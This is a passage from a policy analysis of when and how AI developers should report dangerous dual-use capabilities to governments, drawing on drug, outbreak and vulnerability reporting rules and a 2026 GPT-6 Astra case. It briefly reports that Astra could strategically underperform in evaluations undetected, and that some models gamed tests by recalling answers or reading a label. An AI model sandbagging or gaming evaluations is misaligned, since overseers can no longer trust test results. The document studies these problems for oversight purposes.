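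Short deadlines have also brought the FDA many reports of little use. Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, reviewed urgent reports from cancer drug trials. The FDA's cancer office had received an average of more than 17,000 a year. They chose 160 reports from 2015 at random and found only 22, or 14 per cent, informative, even though the FDA had tightened its definitions in 2010 to reduce uninformative reports. Trial sponsors are supposed to send an urgent report only if there is evidence that the drug caused the reaction. But very sick patients suffer many serious events, and a cautious sponsor has little to gain by not reporting one.

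These urgent trial reports resemble capability reports more closely than reports of deaths or malfunctions do, because the sponsor has to judge what its evidence means. If only 14 per cent of AI reports were worth acting on, that might be tolerable at 50 reports a year, since specialists could read them all and would find about seven useful ones. With 5,000 reports a year, the useful ones could easily go unread for longer than the reporting deadline itself.

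### Disease outbreaks

Governments have to warn the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak before anyone is sure how serious it is. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, give a government 24 hours to notify WHO after it assesses an event that may become an international emergency. Officials assess whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, they must notify WHO, even if they have not yet identified the pathogen.

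A capability report would rest on similar grounds, since a company would be describing what might happen, not what already has. The four questions also show how a rule can define suspicion precisely enough to attach a deadline to it. An equivalent rule for AI could require all companies to answer the same questions: whether a model gives substantial help with a listed kind of attack, whether it does so more reliably than existing tools, and whether others are likely to match it soon. Companies might still disagree about the answers.

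A serious weakness of the 24-hour rule is that governments that report promptly may suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The treaty has no fines for governments that fail to report. An AI company that expects export controls or a public rebuke if it reports faces a similar choice, although a national law could penalise it for staying silent.

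Health agencies also use a voluntary target called 7-1-7. It allows 7 days to detect an outbreak after it begins, 1 day to notify the public health authority responsible for acting on it, and 7 days to complete a set of early responses. Because each stage has its own limit, officials can see where they lost time. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* applied the target to past outbreaks in five countries. Later studies cover Thailand (*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*) and Cambodia (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection*).

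| Place and period | Events | Detection within 7 days | Notification within 1 day | Response within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% |
| Cambodia, January 2023–July 2025 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% |

Only about half of the events in Thailand and Cambodia met all three targets. But notification was usually quick, with a median of zero days in all three studies, so at least half of the notifications were sent on the day of detection. The longest delays were in detection. In the five-country study, one outbreak went undetected for 157 days, while the slowest notification took 24 days. In Cambodia, the longest detection time was 149 days and the longest notification time was 4 days. Anthropic's 2026 incidents followed the same pattern.

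None of these studies compares countries that use 7-1-7 with similar countries that do not, so the target may not have caused the results. Cambodia completed its early responses on time in 4 of 8 events in 2023 and in all 23 in the first seven months of 2025, but its health services may have been improving anyway. The data may also omit some of the worst delays. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics for detection* reports that officials in Liberia detected 97 of 134 recorded events within 7 days. Officials left four other events out of the records, mainly because of severe delays in laboratory testing.

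Thailand's results differ from those of the drug and device companies. Thai officials met the one-day notification target in 95 per cent of events involving the most dangerous diseases, compared with 73 per cent overall, whereas drug companies were slower than usual when a patient had died. Part of the difference is probably that reporting is the health officials' job and doesn't lose them sales. A government can also list dangerous diseases in advance, so a doctor who suspects one knows at once to report it. A short list of named capabilities might help AI companies in the same way, though it could not remove their commercial reasons for delay.

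None of the hotel outbreaks in Thailand, which made up 3 per cent of events (roughly 43), met the full target. A hotel loses guests if news of an outbreak gets out, so its managers may be reluctant to call the authorities. Guests may also go home before they fall ill, which makes an outbreak harder to spot. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but AI companies have more in common with the hotels than with a health ministry.

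WHO can collect information about outbreaks from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources as well as from governments. It can then ask the government concerned to verify the information and send an initial reply within 24 hours. This works because an outbreak leaves signs that outsiders can see, such as crowded clinics and unusual deaths. A capability found in a company's own tests leaves no such signs, so a coordinator for AI would need outside evaluators or government testers to do what doctors and journalists do for WHO.

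## When should the time limit start to run?

A reporting deadline needs a trigger, the event that starts the time limit. Dual-use capabilities rarely emerge on a particular day, as incidents usually do. A model gets better at finding software flaws gradually over months of training, and testers see only the improvement that their tests reveal. The trigger is the hardest part of the rule to write, because a company that can choose when it occurs can also choose when its report is due.

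Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's security experts had the model try to break into a widely used web browser. They gave it the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (helpers that work on parts of a task), but none of their own ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets and methods probably differed, so the two results need not conflict, but a company that had only Irregular's results might have underestimated its model.

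A reporting rule also has to specify which version of a model counts, because the same model will do more when its restrictions are loosened. OpenAI loosens restrictions for vetted defenders under a programme called Daybreak Blue. With that access, Astra completed 92 per cent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is usable), compared with 2.4 per cent without it. The 2023 order used the version without safeguards, which is the safer choice.

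A capability can also appear after release. O'Brien and colleagues note that people may draw it out through scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools or lets it work in many steps. A model could then fail a test in June and pass it in September without any change to its weights. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model, to the system card. A rule that required testing only on launch day would not cover such an addition.

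### When has a company discovered something?

SB 53 does not define "discovering", the event that starts California's 15-day limit. A guide carried by Mondaq therefore tells companies' lawyers to define such terms themselves, so in practice each company partly decides when its time limit starts.

The possible discovery dates for a capability can be weeks apart, while those for an incident may be close together. Suppose an automated test records a success on 4 May. A tester reads the log on 6 May, colleagues reproduce the result by 18 May, and the company's safety committee accepts it on 1 June. Each of these could count as the discovery. If a legislature copied California's wording into a rule on capabilities, the report could be due as early as 19 May or as late as 16 June.

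A definition of discovery could specify whose knowledge counts. If the time limit starts when anyone responsible for testing, including a contractor, sees a result, managers can't delay the start by keeping the result from the committee. But a tester who sees one odd result among thousands of logs may not understand it, so the definition must also specify how strong the evidence has to be.

### Six possible triggers

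| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicious result | Early signs, while defenders have most of their lead time | Anything the tests fail to bring out | Dismiss the result as noise, or leave logs unread |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Findings that would persuade a competent outsider, whether or not the company accepts them | Serious dangers that still look less likely than not | Spread the evidence among teams so that nobody sees all of it |
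| Inability to rule the capability out | Plausible dangers, including those that weak tests leave open | Dangers nobody has thought to consider | Rule the capability out on thin evidence |
| Formal finding that a threshold is crossed | Well-supported findings, with few false alarms | The whole period of checking, and skills just below the threshold | Postpone the decision, or raise the threshold |
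| Fixed calendar | Gradual change across all of a company's models | Urgent findings between dates | Run the tests just after a reporting date |
| Fixed stage, such as end of training, first internal use or release | Every model that reaches the stage, whatever the company believes about it | Capabilities that appear between stages or with later tools | Call a release a trial, or a new model an update |

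Starting the time limit at the first suspicious result gives defenders the most time but produces many false alarms. If a company runs 40 tests on each model, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it should expect two false alarms per model. Some alarms will come from flawed tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warns that familiarity with old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another published flaw it recalled.

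A formal finding has the opposite weakness, since it depends on a threshold that the company usually sets. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra scored 0.528, above a simple baseline's 0.288 but below the preliminary threshold of 0.600. If OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.5, Astra would have crossed it. OpenAI consulted experts on the threshold, and it writes that setting one for three newer biology tests "is difficult". Nothing suggests that it chose its thresholds to avoid a finding. But if a legal time limit started when a model crossed a threshold, every company would have a new reason to choose the higher of two defensible thresholds.

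Officials can verify a stage of development much more easily than a developer's state of mind. Of the three stages, first internal use is probably the best. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Release comes too late to give defenders much warning, and the end of training is hard to date. For example, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released Astra itself. First internal use also needs a definition, because OpenAI now restricts use of such models at first, before making them widely available to its staff. A rule could start the time limit on the first day anyone uses the model for ordinary work.

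### Three successes in ten

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 runs of a cyberattack test. The natural estimate of its success rate is 30 per cent, but ten runs are too few to pin the rate down. Statisticians often use Wilson's formula to find the range of true rates compatible with such a result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

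Here *p* is the observed rate (0.3), *n* is the number of runs (10), and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The range is about 11 to 60 per cent.

Suppose a rule set its capability threshold at a 50 per cent success rate. A company with this result from ten runs would not make a formal finding that the model had crossed the threshold, and it could fairly deny having reasonable grounds to believe so. But it could not rule the possibility out, because the range extends to 60 per cent. Of the three triggers, only being unable to rule out a crossing would start the time limit.

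With 30 successes in 100 runs, the range would narrow to between 22 and 40 per cent, which would put the model below the threshold. But if each run took as long as Astra's first browser attack, doing the 90 extra runs one after another would take 109 days. A company with enough computing power could do them at the same time, at considerable expense.

At the low end of the range, where a model succeeds 11 per cent of the time, an attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. In a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders, so the attacker may not get all 20. But a threshold of 50 per cent would be a poor guide to the danger where a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker.

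Suppose that to rule out a capability, a company must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its model succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time. The model would have to fail 29 times in a row. Ten failures would not be enough, because a model with a 10 per cent success rate would fail ten times in a row in about a third of cases.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can give a clearer answer than comparing it with a fixed threshold. On an internal OpenAI test with 22 targets, Astra succeeded on 10 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 1. If the targets are a fair sample of similar ones, the plausible ranges for their success rates are 27 to 65 per cent for Astra and 1 to 22 per cent for Sol. The ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real even though Astra's exact rate is uncertain. A rule could treat a jump of that size as a reason for an early notice, but a company whose models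 improved a little each month might never make such a jump.

These ranges account only for luck, not for poor tools or a model that deliberately does badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hid any ability on its own. Still, it makes a low score weaker evidence that a capability is absent.

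### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company will do as its models reach certain levels of danger. A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

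On Friday 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, citing tests "over the past few days" and expert assessments. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* describes the experts as outsiders, which would mean that people outside the company already had some idea of the danger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes clear that the announcement did not classify the model. OpenAI classified it on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and the rollout began on 3 September.

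Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report the capability to the government within seven days. No such law existed, so the dates in the table are hypothetical.

| Trigger | Starting date | End of the seven days | Compared with the rollout on 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicious result | A few days before 7 August | Before 14 August | About three weeks before |
| Inability to rule it out | 7 August | 14 August | 20 days before |
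| Reasonable grounds to believe | Some time from 7 August to 1 September | 14 August to 8 September | Before or after |
| Formal finding | 1 September | 8 September | 5 days after |
| Release | 3 September | 10 September | 7 days after |
| End of the quarter | 30 September | 7 October | 34 days after |

If the time limit had started at the formal finding, rather than when the capability could no longer be ruled out, the deadline would have been 25 days later, a fifth of a four-month lead time. A defender who waited for the formal finding would also have had almost no warning of the release. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would not say when the model would come out, and the model came out two days later.

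Even the earlier starting date is slightly uncertain. The 7 August announcement dates the conclusion to "last night", meaning 6 August, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates it to 7 August. A one-day difference matters little under a seven-day limit, but it is a third of a 72-hour limit. A rule could avoid this uncertainty by requiring companies to log the time when they reach such conclusions.

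Two Axios articles report on OpenAI's private contact with officials about its Astra model, but neither gives the date on which officials first learned what Astra could do. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", which does not show that officials saw any test results. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra before its release. The review followed a voluntary framework that can give officials up to 30 days with a model, and the White House does not plan to publish it. On 7 August, 27 days before the rollout, OpenAI was still describing government tests of the capability as something it would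 arrange, so officials probably had less than 30 days for those tests.

They could read the public announcement on 7 August. If that counts as reporting, OpenAI reported a week before the hypothetical deadline. But hostile actors could read the announcement too, and it gave power companies and hospitals no details that would help them prepare.

The case is good evidence that a time limit can work if it starts when a developer cannot rule out a capability. OpenAI reached that conclusion within days of the tests. It immediately paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools, which it estimates takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that can do all this because a model *may* be Critical can also send the government a short notice.

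The formal finding took much longer, although the main attacks on the browser and an operating system used at most 53 hours of the model's time. OpenAI had other tests to run and safeguards to build. It had already published its suspicion, so it had little reason to hold back the finding. If a company had told nobody and its deadline started only with the finding, it could easily put off the finding until it was ready to launch.

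OpenAI wrote "cannot rule out" when the phrase had no legal effect. If the phrase started a deadline, lawyers would review every such sentence first, and companies might instead write that testing was continuing. The trigger should therefore depend on what the test results justify, not on how the company describes them.

A reporting rule could keep inconclusive results from postponing a report by adopting a default that OpenAI uses when monitoring its models. When an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under a similar rule for capabilities, a company would have a few days after a suspicious result to rule the capability out. If it didn't, the time limit for reporting would start automatically.

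### Does a deadline reward not looking?

A company can't report a capability it doesn't know about, so a deadline that runs from discovery may discourage companies from finding out. Consider a hypothetical case in which three developers have equally dangerous models. All three begin using their models internally on 8 June and release them on 1 September, and the law gives them seven days from discovery to report.

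The early tester runs demanding tests immediately, finds the capability on 10 June and must report it by 17 June. The late tester puts off its tests, finds the same capability on 28 August and has until 4 September to report it, three days after release. The weak tester runs a short, cheap test in June, finds nothing and never has to report. The early tester has done the most for public safety, but it is the only one that must risk a leak or an official reaction before its launch.

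This objection is a prediction based on incentives, because no deadline for reporting capabilities has yet been in force long enough to show whether companies respond this way. Developers also test because they want to know what their product can do and don't want to learn about a dangerous skill from news reports. Those reasons may be enough to make a company run some tests, but they are less likely to make it pay for a difficult extra one, such as a 29-hour attack with dozens of subagents, when a quicker test has found nothing.

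Requiring tests at fixed points would deal with companies that test late. If the law required results at first internal use, postponing the tests until August would itself be a violation. Companies that test poorly are harder to catch, because a weak test can satisfy a bare requirement to test. The rule would have to require testing the version without safeguards, using tools at least as good as those available to outsiders, and set a minimum number and length of runs. If a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, ten runs have an 11 per cent chance of showing no success. With 30 runs, the chance falls to about one in 800.

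Detailed requirements go out of date quickly, however. The Astra system card alone reports that OpenAI retired two cyber tests because models had become too good at them. OpenAI also dropped a biology test after some training versions of its models worked out part of the answer from a label in the test's software. A statute that named particular tests could be obsolete before it took effect. An expert office would have to update the list and keep some tests secret so that companies could not train for them.

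The other remedy is to count the days from when a competent developer *should* have known about the capability. If outside researchers found the weak tester's capability in the first week after release, using ordinary tools, a regulator could conclude that a competent test in June would have found it too. The report would then have been due in June. But the weak tester could not have met that deadline, because it did not know the time had started. The rule would penalize careless testing months later, without giving defenders an earlier warning in that case. It could still help with the next model by giving developers a stronger reason to test carefully.

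Proving what a company should have known would be difficult. Few developers work at this level and they keep many of their methods private, so a court would have little to compare a company with. A capability also looks obvious once someone has demonstrated it. The regulator would need records of every test, including those the company planned but abandoned. And if a capability depended on a tool invented in October, no developer could have found it in June. In such a case, the time limit should start when the developer learns of the discovery.

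Starting the time limit when a developer cannot rule out a capability can remove much of the incentive to avoid testing, if the burden of proof falls on the company. A developer that runs no tests cannot rule anything out, so it must report by default, and good testing becomes a way to avoid reporting. OpenAI has adopted a similar presumption for its own planning, which assumes that each new model could reach "High", the level below Critical, in cybersecurity. A presumption alone would be of little use as a basis for reports, though, because the coordinator would learn nothing if every developer sent the same notice about every model. Companies would also be tempted to run the cheapest test that let them declare the danger absent.

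The standard for ruling a capability out must therefore be demanding. Suppose the law gave each of the three developers seven days from first internal use to meet such a standard or send a report. The early tester would report by 15 June. By the same date, the late tester would have to report that it had no results and had not ruled the capability out. The weak tester would have to test properly or send the same notice, because its initial test would not meet the standard. The coordinator would know which notices came with results and could ask government testers to start with the models that nobody had examined.

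A model could pass every required test and still become dangerous months later, when somebody connects it to better tools. If the developer adds the tools, it can repeat the tests first. If an outsider adds them, the developer may not learn of the capability until the outsider reports it.

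## How long should a company have, and what if it is late?

The right number of days depends on how soon someone could misuse the capability, how long a competent check takes, and what the recipient can do with an unconfirmed warning.

The risk of misuse depends mostly on who can use the model. While a model stays inside the company, defenders may have about four months to prepare, and a seven-day reporting limit uses little of that time. Once the model is public and someone has bypassed its safeguards, it could be misused at any point in those seven days. The limit also has to leave time for the people who handle the report next. In the earlier example of a 110-day repair, defenders had to be warned by day 12, so a company that reported on day 7 would leave the coordinator five days to warn them.

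A cyber finding takes days to check. Astra needed 41 hours to break into the official release of the browser. Repeating that attack three times would take just over five days in sequence, or less than two if the company ran the attempts side by side. Biology is slower, because someone may have to make what the model designed. In the virus scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a Defense Department laboratory does this, not the company. They also point out that checking can be a crime, for example if the only way to prove that a design for a controlled substance works is to produce it. A company that had to confirm such a finding before reporting it might never report it.

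An unconfirmed notice is still useful to a government office that has its own testers, because they can repeat the test and check other models for the same ability. But officials should not ask thousands of water companies to replace equipment because of one unconfirmed result. The first notice can therefore be short and tentative, though there is little point in requiring it within hours unless someone is on duty to read it.

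### One limit or several

A single deadline is easy to enforce. Staff know when a report is due without first classifying the finding, and a company can't gain time by choosing a milder category, as some drug companies have done. But the same deadline would apply to very different dangers. Fifteen days is far too long when someone has stolen a dangerous model's weights, while requiring a report within 24 hours for every finding would produce many hurried notices about minor capabilities.

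Moran's bill comes close to a single limit, since only imminent or ongoing dangers would need a faster report than its seven days.

CISA recently moved from flat to graded time limits for repairing software. Its earlier directive to federal civilian agencies set flat limits for fixing flaws listed in a catalogue of those attackers are known to have used, according to the security company Tenable. The 2026 replacement, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, is meant to speed up work on high-risk flaws while "deferring action against low-risk vulnerabilities" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

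CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* explains how an agency works out how long it has to repair a flaw. The agency checks whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether the attack would give them total or partial control. Each of the 16 possible combinations gives a deadline of 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade. For example, if the flaw is not in the catalogue but attackers could automate an attack that gives total control, the agency has 60 days if outsiders cannot reach the system and 3 days if they can.

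These deadlines are for repairing a flaw, not reporting one, and the directive is probably too recent to show whether grading speeds up the urgent repairs. But it shows that an agency can use the answers to a few yes-or-no questions to set a deadline in days.

### Track, Attend and Act

The directive builds on the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created with CISA in 2019. An analyst answers questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to a recommended action. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that SSVC produces a priority label, whereas the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System produces a number. O'Brien and colleagues prefer labels because the numerical score focuses on technical severity and can omit factors such as how widespread a flaw is.

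CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own version. Its inputs are whether attackers are using the flaw, its technical impact, whether they can automate the attack, how widely essential services depend on the product, and the effect on public well-being. The main labels are:

- **Track:** no action for now beyond routine updates, with a fresh look if new information appears (a variant of this label calls for closer monitoring);
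- **Attend:** supervisors get involved, and the repair should come sooner than a routine update;
- **Act:** senior leaders get involved too, and the repair should come as soon as possible.

O'Brien and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI capabilities, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology or a non-governmental body would develop with companies, agencies and researchers. The participants would have to agree on which attributes of a capability matter, such as its potential public impact and how easily people could exploit it, roughly what "low" and "high" mean for each attribute, and which combinations call for which action. Company staff could then work out what to report and when. The proposal does not specify how many days a company would have to report a capability in each category.

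The table shows one way to do so, using three questions. All the cut-offs and time limits in it are illustrative.

- *Severe:* could misuse plausibly kill hundreds of people or do comparable damage? (O'Brien and colleagues would send pressing threats on that scale to the President and the National Security Council.)
- *Easy:* could someone without specialist training get the model to do it?
- *Exposed:* can anyone outside the company's trusted staff reach the capability now, or will they be able to within 30 days?

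| Severe | Easy | Exposed | Category | First notice due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Track | Next quarterly summary |
| No | Yes | No | Track | Next quarterly summary |
| No | No | Yes | Track | Next quarterly summary |
| No | Yes | Yes | Attend | 7 days |
| Yes | No | No | Attend | 7 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Act | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Act | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Act | 24 hours |

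Suppose a company finds that a model it has not released could help a trained virologist make a pathogen more dangerous. The finding is severe but neither easy to use nor exposed, so the company has seven days to report it. If thieves copy the weights on the second day, the finding becomes exposed, and the company has three days from learning of the theft or the rest of the original seven, whichever is shorter.

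A company that has tested a model only with experts may not know whether an amateur could use it. The rule should then assume that an amateur could, because otherwise companies would get more time to report by not testing with amateurs. Some findings would be classed as more urgent than they are, but that does little harm if the first notice is half a page long.

Findings in the Track category still need regular reports. Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that small improvements can add up to a serious danger without any single jump that would cause alarm. Quarterly summaries would let the coordinator see the trend.

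*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which applied SSVC to attacks on language models, warns that different people may answer SSVC's qualitative questions inconsistently, and that the scheme may work less well where one organisation has several roles. An AI company can be finder, manufacturer and defender at once, and it has a commercial interest in choosing the milder answers. Before attaching fines to the categories, a standards body could give several companies the same 20 invented findings and count how often they agree. If they disagreed on half of them, a flat seven-day limit would be fairer.

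A new office could also start with just two deadlines: 24 hours for findings that are both severe and exposed, and seven days for other serious findings. This would provide most of the benefit of grading, and the office could add categories once it had real cases.

### A cyber finding, reported in stages

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a company's tests show that a new model can take control of a simulated water company's pumps. The model succeeds in 4 of 10 runs, given only a general goal. The time limit starts because the company can't rule out a dangerous capability. Only trusted staff can use the model, which the company plans to release in June. The capability is severe and easy to use but not yet exposed, so the first notice is due in three days.

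In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues give a single list of what a capability report should contain. The table divides that list into stages and adds three items to the first notice: a description of the suspected capability, the date of the result and who can use the model. The dates in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | Due | Contents | Published limits for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Thursday 4 March | Developer's name and address; which model; how sensitive the information is; the suspected capability; date of the result; who can use the model | 72 hours in New York, for incidents; 7 days in Moran's bill, for capabilities |
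| Tests | Monday 15 March | All tests for dual-use capabilities during training and before release, with their results, their scale and who took part; computing power, chips, training time and location | Quarterly in the 2024 Commerce proposal |
| Safeguards | Wednesday 31 March | Current and planned safeguards; response plan; remaining uncertainty | Updates at least every four weeks in the EU Code, for incidents |
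| Correction | Two working days after the company accepts that it was wrong | What failed to replicate, and the evidence | Five business days in the EU Code, for sharing a confirmed update to a safety report |

An engineer could write the first notice in an hour. If outsiders could already use the model, the company should also state in that notice what it has done to stop them, rather than wait for the safeguards stage.

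The account of the tests has to include the failures, because four successes in ten attempts mean much less if the company ran 200 and reported the best ten. The details about computing power help officials work out which other developers could already have a similar model.

O'Brien and colleagues would keep a model's architecture, training data, training techniques and fine-tuning techniques out of every report, because thieves could use them to build a competing system. (Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose.) Excluding the fine-tuning techniques is awkward because, in their own virus scenario, researchers bring out the dangerous ability through fine-tuning and added software. A coordinator who didn't know that could hardly judge how easily others might do the same. A company could leave out the techniques but report roughly how much skill, time and money the fine-tuning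 took.

Now suppose that on 8 March an engineer notices that the simulated pumps lacked a password check that real ones have. With the check restored, the model fails 30 times in a row, which meets the standard suggested earlier for ruling a capability out. The company accepts on Wednesday 10 March that the finding was wrong, so it must send a correction by Friday 12 March. The coordinator forwards the correction to everyone who received the first notice, and the company doesn't have to complete the remaining reporting stages. The false alarm has occupied a few government testers for about a week.

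The company should have to send the new test records with the correction. Otherwise it could withdraw an embarrassing notice just by claiming that the result had not held up.

Moran's bill would allow most of this, but it sets no dates for the later reports, so a company could send a vague notice on the seventh day and take months to report the rest.

### What a delay is worth

A company that cared only about profit would report late whenever the delay was worth more than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose it believes that a prompt report has a one-in-five chance of setting back a launch by 14 days, and that it would lose $5 million in profit for each of those days. Reporting late is then worth an expected $14 million (0.2 × 14 × $5 million). The table applies each rule's largest fine to a report 30 days late from a company with annual turnover of $10 billion, although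 only Moran's bill would require a prompt report of a capability found in testing.

| Rule | Largest fine | Chance of detection at which the expected fine equals $14 million |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | None; even certain detection is not enough |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None; even certain detection is not enough |
| Moran's bill | $2 million for each day, or $60 million | 23% |
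| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; here $300 million | 5% |

The state fines are small even for the smallest companies subject to them. A developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than one day's revenue. A legislature that relies on a fine this small is mostly relying on companies' other reasons to comply. A company caught hiding a danger might lose customers and face lawsuits, and many managers would obey the law anyway.

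The maximum is also probably more than a company would pay, because Moran's bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to offer a hearing and consider the company's culpability, its past violations and any good-faith effort to comply.

Another weakness of a flat fine is that a company pays no more for being a month late than for being a day late. Illinois does charge large developers by the day for failing to file their registration documents, at a rate of $1,000 a day according to National Law Review, or $365,000 for a whole year. Moran's daily fine is large enough to give a late company a reason to hurry.

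Daily fines can also discourage a late company from reporting at all, because a company that is 60 days late could owe $120 million as soon as it reports. The rule should therefore greatly reduce the fine, but not waive it, for a company that reports honestly before anyone starts asking questions. Commerce could probably do this under Moran's bill by giving weight to good faith.

Legislators could also use the bill's legal protections as an incentive to report on time, since the bill does not clearly limit them to reports that meet the deadline. Removing protection from every late report would be a mistake because it would give companies that had missed the deadline another reason to stay silent. It would be safer to remove it only when a company deliberately delayed.

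### Catching a late report

The best evidence that a company reported late is a dated log of every test, including those it abandoned. Officials could demand this log under Moran's bill. A company could alter the log before handing it over, but there is an inexpensive way to detect this. Each day, the company would send an outside body a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from its contents. The code reveals nothing about the tests, but if anyone later changed the log, the code would no longer match.

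Auditors could compare these records with the discovery dates the company reported. According to National Law Review, Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors from 2028, and those auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. An annual audit might not uncover a delay in March until the following winter, which would be too late to help defenders but early enough to fine the company. Because the Illinois law sets no short deadline for reporting capabilities, its auditors would look for late capability reports only if the company had promised a deadline in its own framework.

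Employees may know about a delay months before an auditor does. The tester who saw the first success knows when it happened, and if there were a legal deadline, could work out exactly when the company was in breach. Illinois protects covered employees who report a violation of the act or warn of a danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, though anonymity offers little protection if only three people saw the result. Moran's bill has no whistleblower protection, which is a serious omission because the bill relies on companies to date their own discoveries.

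Protection for employees may not cover a tester who works for an outside firm, so O'Brien and colleagues want the law to forbid retaliation by contracting parties as well as employers. They also want disclosures to go to officials who understand AI risk, because existing government hotlines don't have such experts by default. An official who can't tell an alarming test result from a routine one may set the warning aside for weeks.

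A company's later publications can also reveal that it reported late. If its system card in June describes an attack that its model first completed in February, and the coordinator heard nothing until May, the company would need to explain the delay. Companies can leave the dates out, so a rule could require them to give the date of each important result when they release a model. The coordinator can also compare developers. If three companies report a capability and a fourth releases an equally strong model without a report, the coordinator has good reason to inspect the fourth company's logs.

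If logs, audits, employees and publications each had a 15 per cent chance of exposing a given delay, and the four were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 per cent. That is about twice the chance that Moran's maximum fine requires in the example. But the four are not independent, because a company that keeps a result out of its logs also hides it from the auditor. If the company also never releases the model or publishes the result, only the people who saw the test can reveal the delay.

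## What deadlines should bind evaluators and outside researchers?

Someone outside the developer may be the first to notice a dual-use capability, but a deadline that suits one kind of outside tester may discourage another from testing. An evaluator under contract often has deep access to the model, but the developer chose it, may be paying it and has bound it to confidentiality. An independent researcher usually has only the access that any customer has, has no duty to report and may publish. A government tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works for the state but often sees an unreleased model only because its developer agreed.

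### What a contracted evaluator may reveal

Under an agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

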